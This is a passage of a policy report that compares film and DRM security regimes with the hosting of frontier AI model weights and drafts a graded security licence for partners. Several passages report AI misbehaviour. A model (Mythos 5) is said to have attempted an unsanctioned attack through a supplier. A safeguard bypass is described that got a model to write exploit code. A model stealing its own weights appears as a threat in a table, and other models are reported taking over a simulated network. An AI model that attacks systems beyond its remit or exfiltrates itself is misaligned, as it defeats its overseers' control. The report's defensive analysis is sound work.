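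The projector has weaker protection because maintenance staff need to get inside it. When a cinema installs one, an authorised person must inspect it for tampering and pair it with the media block, which DCI calls a "marriage". If anyone later separates the two, the system records it.

### Logs and hidden marks

DCI describes its approach as "control lightly, audit tightly". A film should fail to play only in the wrong place, at the wrong time, on equipment that the film's owner hasn't approved, or when security equipment has failed or shows signs of tampering.

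The media block keeps at least twelve months of signed and numbered records. A projectionist who ran a private showing within the dates the key allowed couldn't delete its record without leaving a gap in the numbers. The records pass through the cinema's ordinary computers on their way to the distributor, but those computers can't forge the signature, so the distributor doesn't have to trust them. If the logging system fails, the media block must stop working.

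Someone still has to read the logs, which the cinema extracts and reports to distributors if its contracts require it. According to Cinepedia, rights owners often think it is enough to trust the public keys that equipment makers supply, which suggests that some owners audit less strictly than DCI intended.

The media block can also hide a forensic mark in the picture and sound while the film plays. The mark has 35 bits: 16 record the time to the nearest quarter of an hour, and 19 identify the location. Every five minutes of film must contain the whole mark, though an investigator may need half an hour of footage to read it. The mark must survive cropping, compression and rescaling. DCI requires every media block to have this feature, but a film's owner can choose not to use it.

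An audience member with a camcorder can still record the film. Investigators could use the mark to identify the screen and the time of the showing, but not who recorded it. According to Piracy Monitor's *Digital Cinema Specfication v1.4 includes anti-piracy guidelines*, the 2020 version of the specification still uses managed keys, logs and marks.

### Testing the media block

Media blocks must be certified under FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. Government-recognised laboratories test them, and they must reach the third of the standard's four levels in most areas, including physical security. *Certificate #1667*, issued by the US standards agency NIST, covers the Qube Secure Media Block. NIST has since moved this certificate to its historical list because NIST's requirements for random-number generators changed. A certificate can therefore go out of date even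 if nobody has attacked the product.

DCI has its own compliance test plan, which covers the rest of the specification. *DCI’s testing plan clears last hurdle for D-Cinema equipment makers* (von Sychowski, 2007) reported that DCI published the plan in October 2007 and said it would license outside facilities to run the tests. Keio University's *Digital cinema technology* advertises one such service. All this is much stricter than the self-assessment that Microsoft accepts for a finished SL3000 television.

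But the specification is binding only if a studio requires it. Widescreen Review (2006) published a statement that DCI would not certify equipment and that each studio would decide what proof of compliance to require, if any. Competition law is a likely reason, since rivals may break it by agreeing on whose products to accept.

The studios were also willing to compromise. In October 2008, insiders warned that projectors using Texas Instruments' DLP Cinema technology might fail the FIPS requirement, according to *Compliance a Focus of D-Cinema Rollout* (2008). A DLP Cinema manager replied that the company had a "work-around" that the studios found acceptable. The studios wanted cinemas to go digital, and rejecting a major supplier's projectors could have delayed the switch.

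### Vendors who have to open the film

Sound editors have to stop, cut and replace the material, so a sealed player is little use to them. For vendors like these, the studios rely on assessments of the vendor's whole business.

The Trusted Partner Network (TPN) began as a joint venture between the MPAA and the Content Delivery & Security Association, both of which already ran such assessments. Robbins's *Introduction and Overview* (2017) presented it as a single global directory of "trusted partner" vendors. It launched in 2018, according to TV Technology's *Trusted Partner Network Expands Its Content Security Program*. The MPAA, since renamed the Motion Picture Association (MPA), is now the sole owner.

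TPN's list of security controls is the MPA's *Content Security Best Practices*. TV Technology's *MPA's Trusted Partner Network Expands Content Security Efforts* reported that, with version 5.0, TPN began to assess software and cloud systems as well as offices and home working.

TPN awards "shields" to show a vendor's progress. A vendor earns a Blue Shield by answering a questionnaire about its own security and publishing the answers, according to APEX's *TPN Enhances Shield Tier System to Strengthen Content Security*. A Gold Shield requires an assessment, but under the original rules a vendor could hold one without fixing the problems the assessor found. Post Magazine's *TPN's new 'Shield' tier provides clearer insight into vendor security* (2025) announced two more tiers, Silver and Gold Star, which reflect the vendor's work on those problems and TPN's review of that work.

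*A Clearer Path to Stronger Security*, by TPN's president, Davies, reports that 96% of assessments have found security gaps and that 90% of TPN's members work on unreleased material. Common faults across nearly 1,000 assessments include poor firewall control, weak management of known vulnerabilities and a lack of penetration testing. A studio that hired only vendors with no reported gaps would have had very few to choose from. But the 96% includes gaps of any size, so it doesn't show how many vendors would have been easy to steal from.

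An assessment therefore informs a studio's choice of vendors, but each studio makes that choice itself. The Motion Picture Association states that compliance with its list is "strictly voluntary" and that "this is not an accreditation program". A studio may keep a vendor despite serious gaps, and a good assessment doesn't rule out a later break-in.

### Larson Studios

One of the best-known thefts from a vendor happened in December 2016, before TPN existed, when a group called The Dark Overlord broke into Larson Studios, a Hollywood company that does sound work for television. According to CIO Dive, the group had been searching the internet for PCs with old versions of Windows and hadn't singled Larson out.

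The thieves took the first ten of thirteen episodes from season five of *Orange Is the New Black*, which Netflix called its most popular original series. They also claimed to have dozens of other titles, which IBTimes UK listed in *'Dark Overlord' Netflix hackers reportedly stole 36 other movies and TV shows*.

Larson contacted the FBI and paid the ransom of 50 bitcoin, then worth about $50,000. Fortune (2017) reported that Larson didn't tell the studios at first because the hackers had warned it not to. The studios found out when the hackers demanded money from them too. Netflix refused to pay, and the hackers released the episodes online at the end of April 2017, about six weeks before the premiere. They told TheWrap (*Dark Overlord Hackers*) that they were punishing Larson for talking to the FBI.

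Larson's silence about the theft was arguably a worse failure than using an old PC. Until the studios knew, they couldn't bring forward a release or look for the same weakness at other vendors. But the silence was understandable, because Larson stood to lose its customers and thought it could buy the files back.

Variety's *How Hollywood Got Hacked* (2017) reports that some studios left Larson once they heard the full story, but most stayed and helped it improve its security. CyberScoop reports that Larson spent a six-figure sum on the improvements. It now encrypts files by default and stores picture and sound separately, so a thief who reaches one store should get only the picture or only the sound.

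It is unclear whether anyone had assessed Larson before the theft. A competent assessor would probably have noticed an outdated PC that strangers could reach from the internet. A Variety reporter told NPR that the large studios had tightened their security after the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures (Connecticut Public, 2017). The hackers didn't need to attack Netflix, because a much smaller company held the same episodes.

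### Iyuno

TPN had been running for six years when unreleased material leaked from Iyuno, which dubs and subtitles films and programmes. Iyuno was a far bigger company than Larson, with 67 offices in 34 countries. On 9 August 2024 it confirmed "unauthorized access to confidential content".

*Hacker leaks upcoming episodes of Netflix shows online following security breach* (Cluley, 2024) reports that the leaked material ranged from short clips to complete episodes. The Netflix titles included the second season of *Arcane* and the animated film *Spellbound*, according to Cartoon Brew. The leak also affected other distributors, including Crunchyroll, which was about to release the third season of *Re:Zero*. Iyuno sometimes received unfinished versions a year before release, according to a comment in What's on Netflix's *Netflix “Aggressively Taking Action” Against Leaks As Source Is Revealed*.

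Netflix listed Iyuno as a "Preferred Fulfillment Partner", but that was Netflix's own label and doesn't establish that Iyuno had any TPN shield. It's hard to count the leak for or against TPN without knowing whether TPN had assessed Iyuno, or what an assessor found. The leak does show that preferred status with Netflix was not enough to keep the films safe.

Netflix tried to get the material taken offline. In its statement, Iyuno said it was investigating and would try to identify the people responsible, but it did not explain how the intruder got in, so other vendors could learn little from the statement.

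### What a short list of partners made possible

The controls in cinemas depend on there being relatively few screens. A distributor can address a key to each media block because it knows which unit is in which auditorium. The 19 bits for location in DCI's forensic mark can distinguish about 524,000 places, more than three for every screen in the world. Marking each of Widevine's 5 billion devices the same way would take 33 bits. The industry can also have someone inspect every projector at installation, which would be impractical for televisions.

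A developer could copy this arrangement, including the time-limited keys, at a small cost relative to the value of a frontier model. It would work best for a partner that only runs the model. A cinema has to show the film but has no use for the decrypted file, so studios can deny it access to the file without interfering with screenings. Similarly, a partner that sells access to a model needs the model's answers, but its staff may never need to see the weights. If the partner retrains the model or rewrites the software that runs it, however, some of its engineers may need the decrypted weights, as Larson's editors needed the episodes.

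Having a short list of such partners helped the studios mostly after the theft. They knew which company had lost their episodes, and they could withdraw work from it or help it rebuild its network. But they hadn't known that one of its PCs was out of date, and for a time they didn't know about the theft either. The damage was tolerable partly because Netflix was going to release the episodes in June anyway. A developer whose partner hid a theft of weights would have no planned release to limit the harm.

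## Who holds frontier weights outside the developer, and on what terms?

Most organisations that use a frontier model never hold its weights. When a bank uses Anthropic's model Claude to summarise a contract, for example, it sends the contract over the internet and gets a summary back, while the weights stay on the machine that runs the model. The bank is a customer, and only the company whose machine holds the weights is a model partner.

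In spring 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Because the contractors had taken no weights, they could not keep using the models after losing the connection.

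### Claude on three clouds

Anthropic sells Claude directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, can use Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's own service for running models, or through the Claude Platform on AWS, which gives them Anthropic's native platform.

On Bedrock, models run only inside an account that Bedrock owns and model developers can't enter, according to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*. Amazon designed it this way to keep customers' data from the developers, but it also means that a developer such as Anthropic has to rely on Amazon to guard its model's weights there.

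Amazon gives its own staff access only to the systems they need for a task, and logs and audits access to systems that handle customer data. AWS says the design of Mantle, its newer software for running models on Bedrock, removes "any technical means for AWS operators to access customer data". This promise covers the customer's prompts and the model's answers, but not the weights, which belong to the developer.

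Amazon has published much less about how it protects weights. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a statement AWS issued at the end of June 2026, its security chief, Herzog, set a goal of making AWS "the most secure place to run any workload". The statement credits Bedrock Mantle with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights", but it lists no controls, names no outside tester and doesn't specify which attackers the protection should stop. A design that keeps operators away from prompts may well keep them away from weights too, since a machine needs both in memory to answer a request, but a licence would have to require this explicitly.

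Mantle also runs open-weight models, which need no such protection from theft because anyone can download the weights. Amazon added six of these models to Bedrock in February 2026, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*, 2026).

Google's arrangement is similar. *Claude at scale on Google Cloud* (Larbi and Nardini, 2026) explains that Claude runs on infrastructure Google manages and that customers send it requests. If an American region runs short of computing capacity, Google can redirect a request to a European one. Google must therefore keep working copies of the weights in several places, or be able to load them there quickly. Larbi and Nardini describe many security features, such as a perimeter that stops a customer's data from leaking out, but all of them protect the customer, and they give no security terms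 for Claude's weights.

Microsoft offers Claude through its Foundry service but may not hold the weights. When the service launched in November 2025, Anthropic's documentation described the models as running on Anthropic's infrastructure, with Microsoft handling access and billing. Under that arrangement, Microsoft would be a reseller and would not need a licence to hold weights.

The developer and the host can also have conflicting aims. With Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that customers' data be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. The analyst firm Securosis complained that Amazon had broken the promise that made its Bedrock service worth using, to be a neutral party between companies and model developers. A licence that let a developer monitor how people use its model would cause the same dispute with any host that had promised its customers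 privacy.

### OpenAI's and Google's models

Microsoft has hosted OpenAI's models longer than any other partner. It runs them on its own Azure machines, and according to its documentation, the service does not interact with any service OpenAI operates. Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 under an agreement the two companies announced in October 2025, so OpenAI could hardly withdraw the weights the way a DRM licensor withdraws keys from a television maker.

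Amazon now serves both OpenAI's latest GPT models and Anthropic's latest Claude models through Mantle, according to AWS's *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock*. One host can therefore hold the weights of two rival developers, and a serious flaw in its software could expose both sets.

Google supplies its Gemini models to customers who want to run them on their own premises through Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that sits in the customer's data centre and can operate without an internet connection. As with a cinema's media block, the customer controls the building but is not supposed to be able to open the machine. To protect the weights from the customer, Google relies partly on confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in a processor's memory. But a disconnected machine does not need new keys from Google, so Google would have difficulty cutting it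 off.

Apple is a different sort of partner because it builds on Gemini. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Gemini and that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and servers. Weights derived from Gemini would then be stored on Apple's machines, but the announcement included no security terms for them.

The US government also holds weights. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for use by scientists at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories. These laboratories design nuclear weapons and have guarded secrets for decades, so they may well protect the weights better than OpenAI could. OpenAI announced what the scientists would use the model for, but not what Los Alamos must do if someone steals the weights.

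| Arrangement | Machines that hold the weights | Who controls access to them | Public security terms for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | Amazon's | Amazon | A general assurance from Amazon, and Anthropic's list of partner controls |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Google's | Google | Anthropic's list of partner controls |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic's, at launch | Anthropic, at launch | Anthropic's own security policy |
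| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft's | Microsoft | No detailed terms |
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | Amazon's | Amazon | A general assurance from Amazon |
| Gemini on customers' premises | The customer's site | Google's software, in the customer's building | Hardware encryption |
| Gemini-based models at Apple | Apple's | Apple | None announced |
| OpenAI model at Los Alamos | The US government's | The laboratory | None announced |

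Anyone can read the HDCP licence and find out what a device maker owes for a breach. The contracts under which hosts hold frontier weights are private, so an outsider can't tell whether a host would owe anything for losing a model.

### What Anthropic requires of a host

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 2.2, from May 2025, applied a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) to models above certain capability thresholds. The security part of ASL-3 required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and to document how its models would meet the standard in "a third-party partner's environment".

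A report Anthropic published the same month, when it first applied ASL-3, lists the controls partners must have. They include multi-factor authentication, code review by more than one person, role-based access, checks that nobody has altered the software, separation from other systems, protection against insiders, audit logs and penetration tests. Partners also need an approval process for access to model deployments.

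Anthropic describes its own controls in more detail. An employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a control it called preliminary. Weights are very large files, so a low enough limit would slow a theft and give the company time to notice it. The list for partners requires "equivalent" controls but doesn't mention this limit.

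The list is a reasonable start on robustness rules for a host. It specifies the controls but not how hard each must be to defeat, who checks them, or what happens if one is missing. Anthropic may well have settled those matters in its private contracts.

Anthropic has since dropped the clause on partners' environments. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy had set out the mitigations each capability level would require. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has no separate section on third-party environments. The company promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, and the officer responsible for the policy must review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it.

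A partner's duties now follow indirectly from those two promises. If ASL-3 protections include the 2025 list of partner controls, Anthropic has to keep requiring those controls or something as good. It must also publish regular risk reports, and either maintain the protections they describe or report any changes. Anthropic's February 2026 report has an appendix on the security of model weights.

For more dangerous models, Anthropic's policy recommends security "roughly in line with" the fourth level of the research organisation RAND's scale. Anthropic presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry and does not commit to meeting it on its own. The policy links stronger models to stronger security, as a graded licence would, but it has no published grades for partners.

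### The dispute over cloud hosting

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic was already breaking version 2.2 of its policy by hosting Claude in other companies' data centres. That version listed "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers Anthropic had to withstand. Claude was available in many Amazon and Google cloud regions, so Habryka inferred that its weights were in many of those companies' ordinary data centres. He made the same inference about Microsoft, which had just announced it would offer Claude.

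If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a team to steal the weights, the team could get physical access to the machines. With the executive's help, it could also alter access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a different server. Habryka argued that a competent team with unlimited physical access could read the weights out of a running machine. If he was right, Anthropic was not protected against three of the world's best-resourced corporate teams, all at companies with their own AI businesses.

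Habryka thought this was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk in the next year at about 6%. He complained that Anthropic was not keeping a specific promise, but he did not call the hosting reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, with no exceptions for clouds. He couldn't discuss particular partnerships. A colleague argued that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope because version 2.2 excluded "sophisticated insiders", which the colleague took to include people at partner companies with authorised access to the weights. The colleague also thought that the main danger from models of that generation came from individuals and small terrorist groups, which would not have an Amazon executive's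 help.

The policy's wording partly supports each side. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, "access to systems that process model weights". On its own, that definition could cover many people at a cloud company. But it appears in a footnote to the words "internal employees", and Anthropic's change log justifies the exclusion by referring to "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". Most readers would take that to mean Anthropic's own employees, so Habryka's reading seems better.

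The colleague later narrowed the claim, saying that the policy did cover people at a partner company who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. The colleague had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against such people, but had not followed every detail of how Anthropic vetted its partners' controls.

The remaining factual question was whether a data centre's own staff could extract the weights without permission. One participant in the debate pointed out that Amazon's servers have no administrator account that can override their protections, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. Habryka's side answered that people with physical access to machines have often broken into them. Neither side could settle the question in public because the necessary evidence is in Anthropic's confidential vetting of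 its partners.

The 2026 rewrite removed the disputed list of attackers, so the argument over version 2.2 is mostly historical, but the same ambiguity would be a serious fault in a licence. Kaleidescape and DVD CCA spent years arguing about who counted as a "casual user", and "insider" could cause just as much trouble. A contract for weights should state whether the host must protect them from its own executives, engineers and security guards.

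### Leaks by people with permission

Two developers have already had weights leaked by people they trusted with them. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to academics, government bodies and other researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan.

Meta sent takedown notices, but people kept sharing copies. Within days, programmers had the smaller models running on ordinary laptops. Two US senators wrote to Meta that June to ask how it had assessed the risks before sharing the weights. A month later, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

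Meta had a licence and an application process, but these gave it little control once many recipients had ordinary, unencrypted copies. A recipient who broke the licence could expect to stay anonymous, and the terms did not bind anyone who downloaded the files from someone else.

The second leak involved far fewer recipients. In January 2024 an unknown user posted a model called "miqu" online, and people who tried it suspected it came from Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Mistral had watermarked that version, which may have helped it trace the source.

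Mensch responded mildly, suggesting that the person who had posted the model might credit Mistral. The company had little to lose from the leak of an old model, and it gives away the weights of many others. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would treat a partner that let its best model leak. But it shows that having few customers and a watermark is not enough to prevent a leak, since one employee with access to the file could post it.

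In both cases the recipients held files they could copy, whereas a cloud customer receives only the model's outputs. A developer that gives someone unprotected files relies on everyone with access not to copy them.

### A government sets the terms

Governments can also decide who may use a model, whatever the developer and its partners have agreed, as Anthropic learned in June 2026. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defending computer systems.

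These products are graded differently from film resolutions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones, as one of Fable's main safeguards. Because the classifiers are separate from the model, a thief who copied Fable's weights from a host could leave them behind and would have much of what makes Mythos dangerous. By contrast, someone who steals an SD film doesn't get the UHD picture. Adding classifiers is therefore not enough to make a model safe to hold on a weakly protected server.

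On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control directive requiring it to suspend access to both products for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

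The concern came from Amazon, one of the companies that host Claude. Its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models, including some from other developers, and found they could do the same. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time.

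The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "certain trusted partners" in a letter (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

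Anthropic also announced commitments to give government officials early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier work, so it is unclear how much of it the government obtained by imposing the controls.

The directive cut off Anthropic's customers from Fable 5 the same day, with no hearing beforehand and no published standard for restoring access. By contrast, a manufacturer using HDCP can contest a revocation for about four months while its keys keep working. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

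*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets the tiers of access, by what published criteria, and what recourse is open to those who are refused. It also criticises an executive order, published by the White House on 2 June, that provides for the US government to preview powerful models before anyone else. The previews are voluntary, and a classified threshold determines which models are covered. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which gives officials powers to examine models on a published legal basis. The American approach set no public test for becoming a "trusted partner", so a company that wanted Mythos 5 in June could not look up how to qualify, whereas a television maker can read the SL3000 rules before it designs a product.

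The directive also restricted access by nationality, which a licence based only on a partner's security would ignore. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. The same problem could extend to a host's staff, because an order against access by "any foreign national", read literally, might cover a foreign engineer who maintains the servers.

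The suspension took effect quickly because customers could use the model only by sending requests to Anthropic, which could stop answering them. If a foreign ministry had held the weights on a disconnected machine, the government could have ordered Anthropic to stop supporting the model, but switching it off would have required the ministry's cooperation. RUSI points out that allied users now know they can lose an American model overnight, and expects this to strengthen demands for national control over AI. Some governments may respond by asking to hold the weights themselves, and a developer would find it much harder to withdraw access from any that did.

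## What would a graded licence for model weights contain?

No developer has published a complete licence in which a partner's verified security determines which models it may hold. The draft below combines terms from existing rules and proposals, each with its source cited, with uncited terms invented to fill the gaps.

### Graded terms that already exist

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), since withdrawn, came closest to such a licence. It set conditions for storing the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. A company headquartered in the United States or one of 18 other listed economies, such as Japan or Germany, could keep weights in most other countries if its site met certain security requirements. This permission excluded Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Companies from unlisted countries had to apply for a licence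 and faced a presumption of denial.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set some concrete security requirements for data centres. A site had to meet the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The bureau could audit an approved data centre and revoke its approval. Sites had until January 2026 to meet the storage requirements.

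But the rule applied a nationality test to companies before a security test. A Swiss bank with an excellent data centre would have faced a presumption of denial because Switzerland was not on the list.

The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) grades security by what a model can do. A developer that signs must name the attackers its protections are meant to stop, taking account of its models' current and expected capabilities. It may add protections in stages as the models improve. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission could begin enforcing the Act against them on 2 August 2026. Because the developer makes the commitments, it has to pass them on by contract if it stores weights with a cloud company.

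Developers' own safety frameworks also start from the model. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI could not rule out that its then-unreleased Astra model had reached this level, and scaled up its security controls. Anthropic's policy takes a similar approach.

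The US rule graded the hosts, while the EU code and the developers' frameworks grade the models. A graded licence has to grade both and match the host's grade to the model's.

The US rule and the EU code both exempt models weaker than the best downloadable model. This is sensible, since a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. But the US rule measured strength by the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold based on an average of widely used benchmarks. A small model that was unusually good at breaking into computers could have fallen below that threshold. A licence should compare models on each dangerous skill separately, and exempt a model only if a downloadable one matches it on all of them.

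### Five levels of attacker

PlayReady's hardware rules ask whether a "typical consumer" could defeat a protection with professional tools. A better scale for weights comes from the research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed more than 30 experts and identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and military takeover. RAND sorted attackers into five classes and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class that a system should be able to resist. (These levels have nothing to do with PlayReady's SL2000 and SL3000.)

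| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | One protection added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Multi-factor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Storing weights only on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the organisation's own staff | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes them hard to copy |
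| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storing weights on a completely isolated network |

The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 site also needs everything on the SL3 list. SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 four and SL5 eight. RAND considered models that another organisation runs on its own premises, so the levels suit partners as well as developers.

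Two partners that both claim SL3 may still differ greatly, because RAND offered its lists as a starting point, not as a complete standard or compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 protections would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since proposed a first set of requirements for it.

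The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. If that is still roughly right, a developer that demanded SL4 of its partners would be asking them for better security than it has itself.

### Uses, places and assets

The draft licence would let a partner run the model for its own staff or named groups of customers. The partner would need separate permission to train the model further, because engineers who retrain a model may need much freer access to the weights. The partner could not use the model's answers to train an imitation, which RAND lists among the ways to steal a model.

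The licence would cover every modified copy. The US rule did the same for foreign-made versions of controlled models, including those trained further or compressed. The model that leaked from Mistral's customer was a compressed copy, and a carelessly written contract might have allowed someone to argue that it was a different file.

The licence would also specify where the weights may be kept. The EU code requires developers to keep a registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights. In the draft, the partner would submit an equivalent list, down to individual machines, before delivery and could add a machine only with the developer's approval. A partner that wanted a backup in another city would have to list it and protect it equally well because, as RAND points out, a less secure copy gives thieves a way around every other defence.

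The licence would protect four assets: the decrypted weights, their decryption keys, the software that runs the model, and the logs of who did what. It would not cover the developer's research ideas, which are also valuable but better suited to an ordinary confidentiality agreement. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that such ideas exist in code, documents and people's heads, and that some can leak through a brief conversation. A developer can avoid much of the problem by not telling partners how it trained the model.

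### A robustness table for weights

In the draft table, each row applies to partners at the level shown and above.

| Asset | Attacker | What the attacker must be unable to do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext weights | A freelance hacker who has tricked one employee into revealing a password | Reach the machines that hold the weights | SL2 |
| Plaintext weights | Any one employee of the partner, including an executive | Copy the weights to an unlisted machine | SL3 |
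| Plaintext weights | The model itself, using tools that customers have given it | Send its own weights elsewhere | SL3 |
| Plaintext weights | A technician who can open the servers and works secretly for a foreign state | Read the weights from a running machine's memory | SL4 |
| Decryption keys | A criminal group that controls the partner's office network | Obtain a key, or have one sent to an unlisted machine | SL3 |
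| Serving software | A supplier's employee who hides hostile code in an update | Run the altered software on a machine that still receives keys | SL3 |
| Logs | An administrator covering up a theft | Delete or change a record without anyone noticing | SL3 |

The table is this report's own, but most of its attackers come from RAND's classes. The second row settles in advance who counts as an insider, a question that Anthropic's critics and staff argued over. The EU code's definition of an insider threat helps because it expressly includes senior management.

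The third row is included because the EU code also counts AI models as possible insiders. A model that can write and run code may be able to attack the machines around it. According to its list of publications, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned attack through a software supplier. A model stealing its own weights would be a different kind of attack, but the finding is reason enough to include the row.

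No engineer can guarantee that a system meets the standard "must be unable", and a court would have very little to measure under the film licences' usual alternative, "only with difficulty". The draft would therefore define each row by a test. A partner at SL3 would pass if four outside specialists, given eight weeks and full access to its designs and source code, failed to do what the row forbids. The numbers are arbitrary and a developer might prefer others, but both sides could tell afterwards whether the partner had passed. RAND's SL3 list also calls for an elite outside team with access to designs and code.

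### Attackers with better tools

A test like this assumes that skilled attackers are scarce and expensive, which is becoming less true. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in every completed run without human help. The network had strong security controls, and its designers had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

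In April, AISI reported the first model to finish an easier test on a small, weakly defended network, which it did in three of ten attempts. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the harder Zero Energy test in all 12 runs. AISI had expected that test to hold out "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

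Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real partner's data centre in some ways. Nobody was defending the network during the attack, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking requests. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for its predecessor, but none of the most difficult, "Elite" ones. The results suggest that an attacker in RAND's second class could soon do things that RAND assigned to the third or fourth, particularly if someone stole a strong model and ran it without safeguards. They don't show that anyone with $168 could break into an SL4 site.

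HDCP gives makers eighteen months to respond when better tools make their protection inadequate. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated eight months. At the faster rate, task length would grow about fourteenfold in eighteen months. Task length is only a rough measure of danger, but a licence with the same response period would leave weights protected only against the attacks possible eighteen months earlier.

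The draft would therefore put a date on every attacker class. The developer would review the classes every six months, as often as the EU code generally requires an updated report on a developer's most capable models. A surprising result such as AISI's would trigger an extra review within 30 days. A review might give the outside testers the newest models to work with, or move a row of the table from SL4 down to SL3. Much of the extra work would fall on partners, so the contract should limit unscheduled reviews to those prompted by evidence from a named list of testing bodies.

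### Certificates and keys

Each site would receive its own level, because a cloud company might run one exceptionally secure building and forty ordinary ones, and a single certificate for the whole company would hide the difference.

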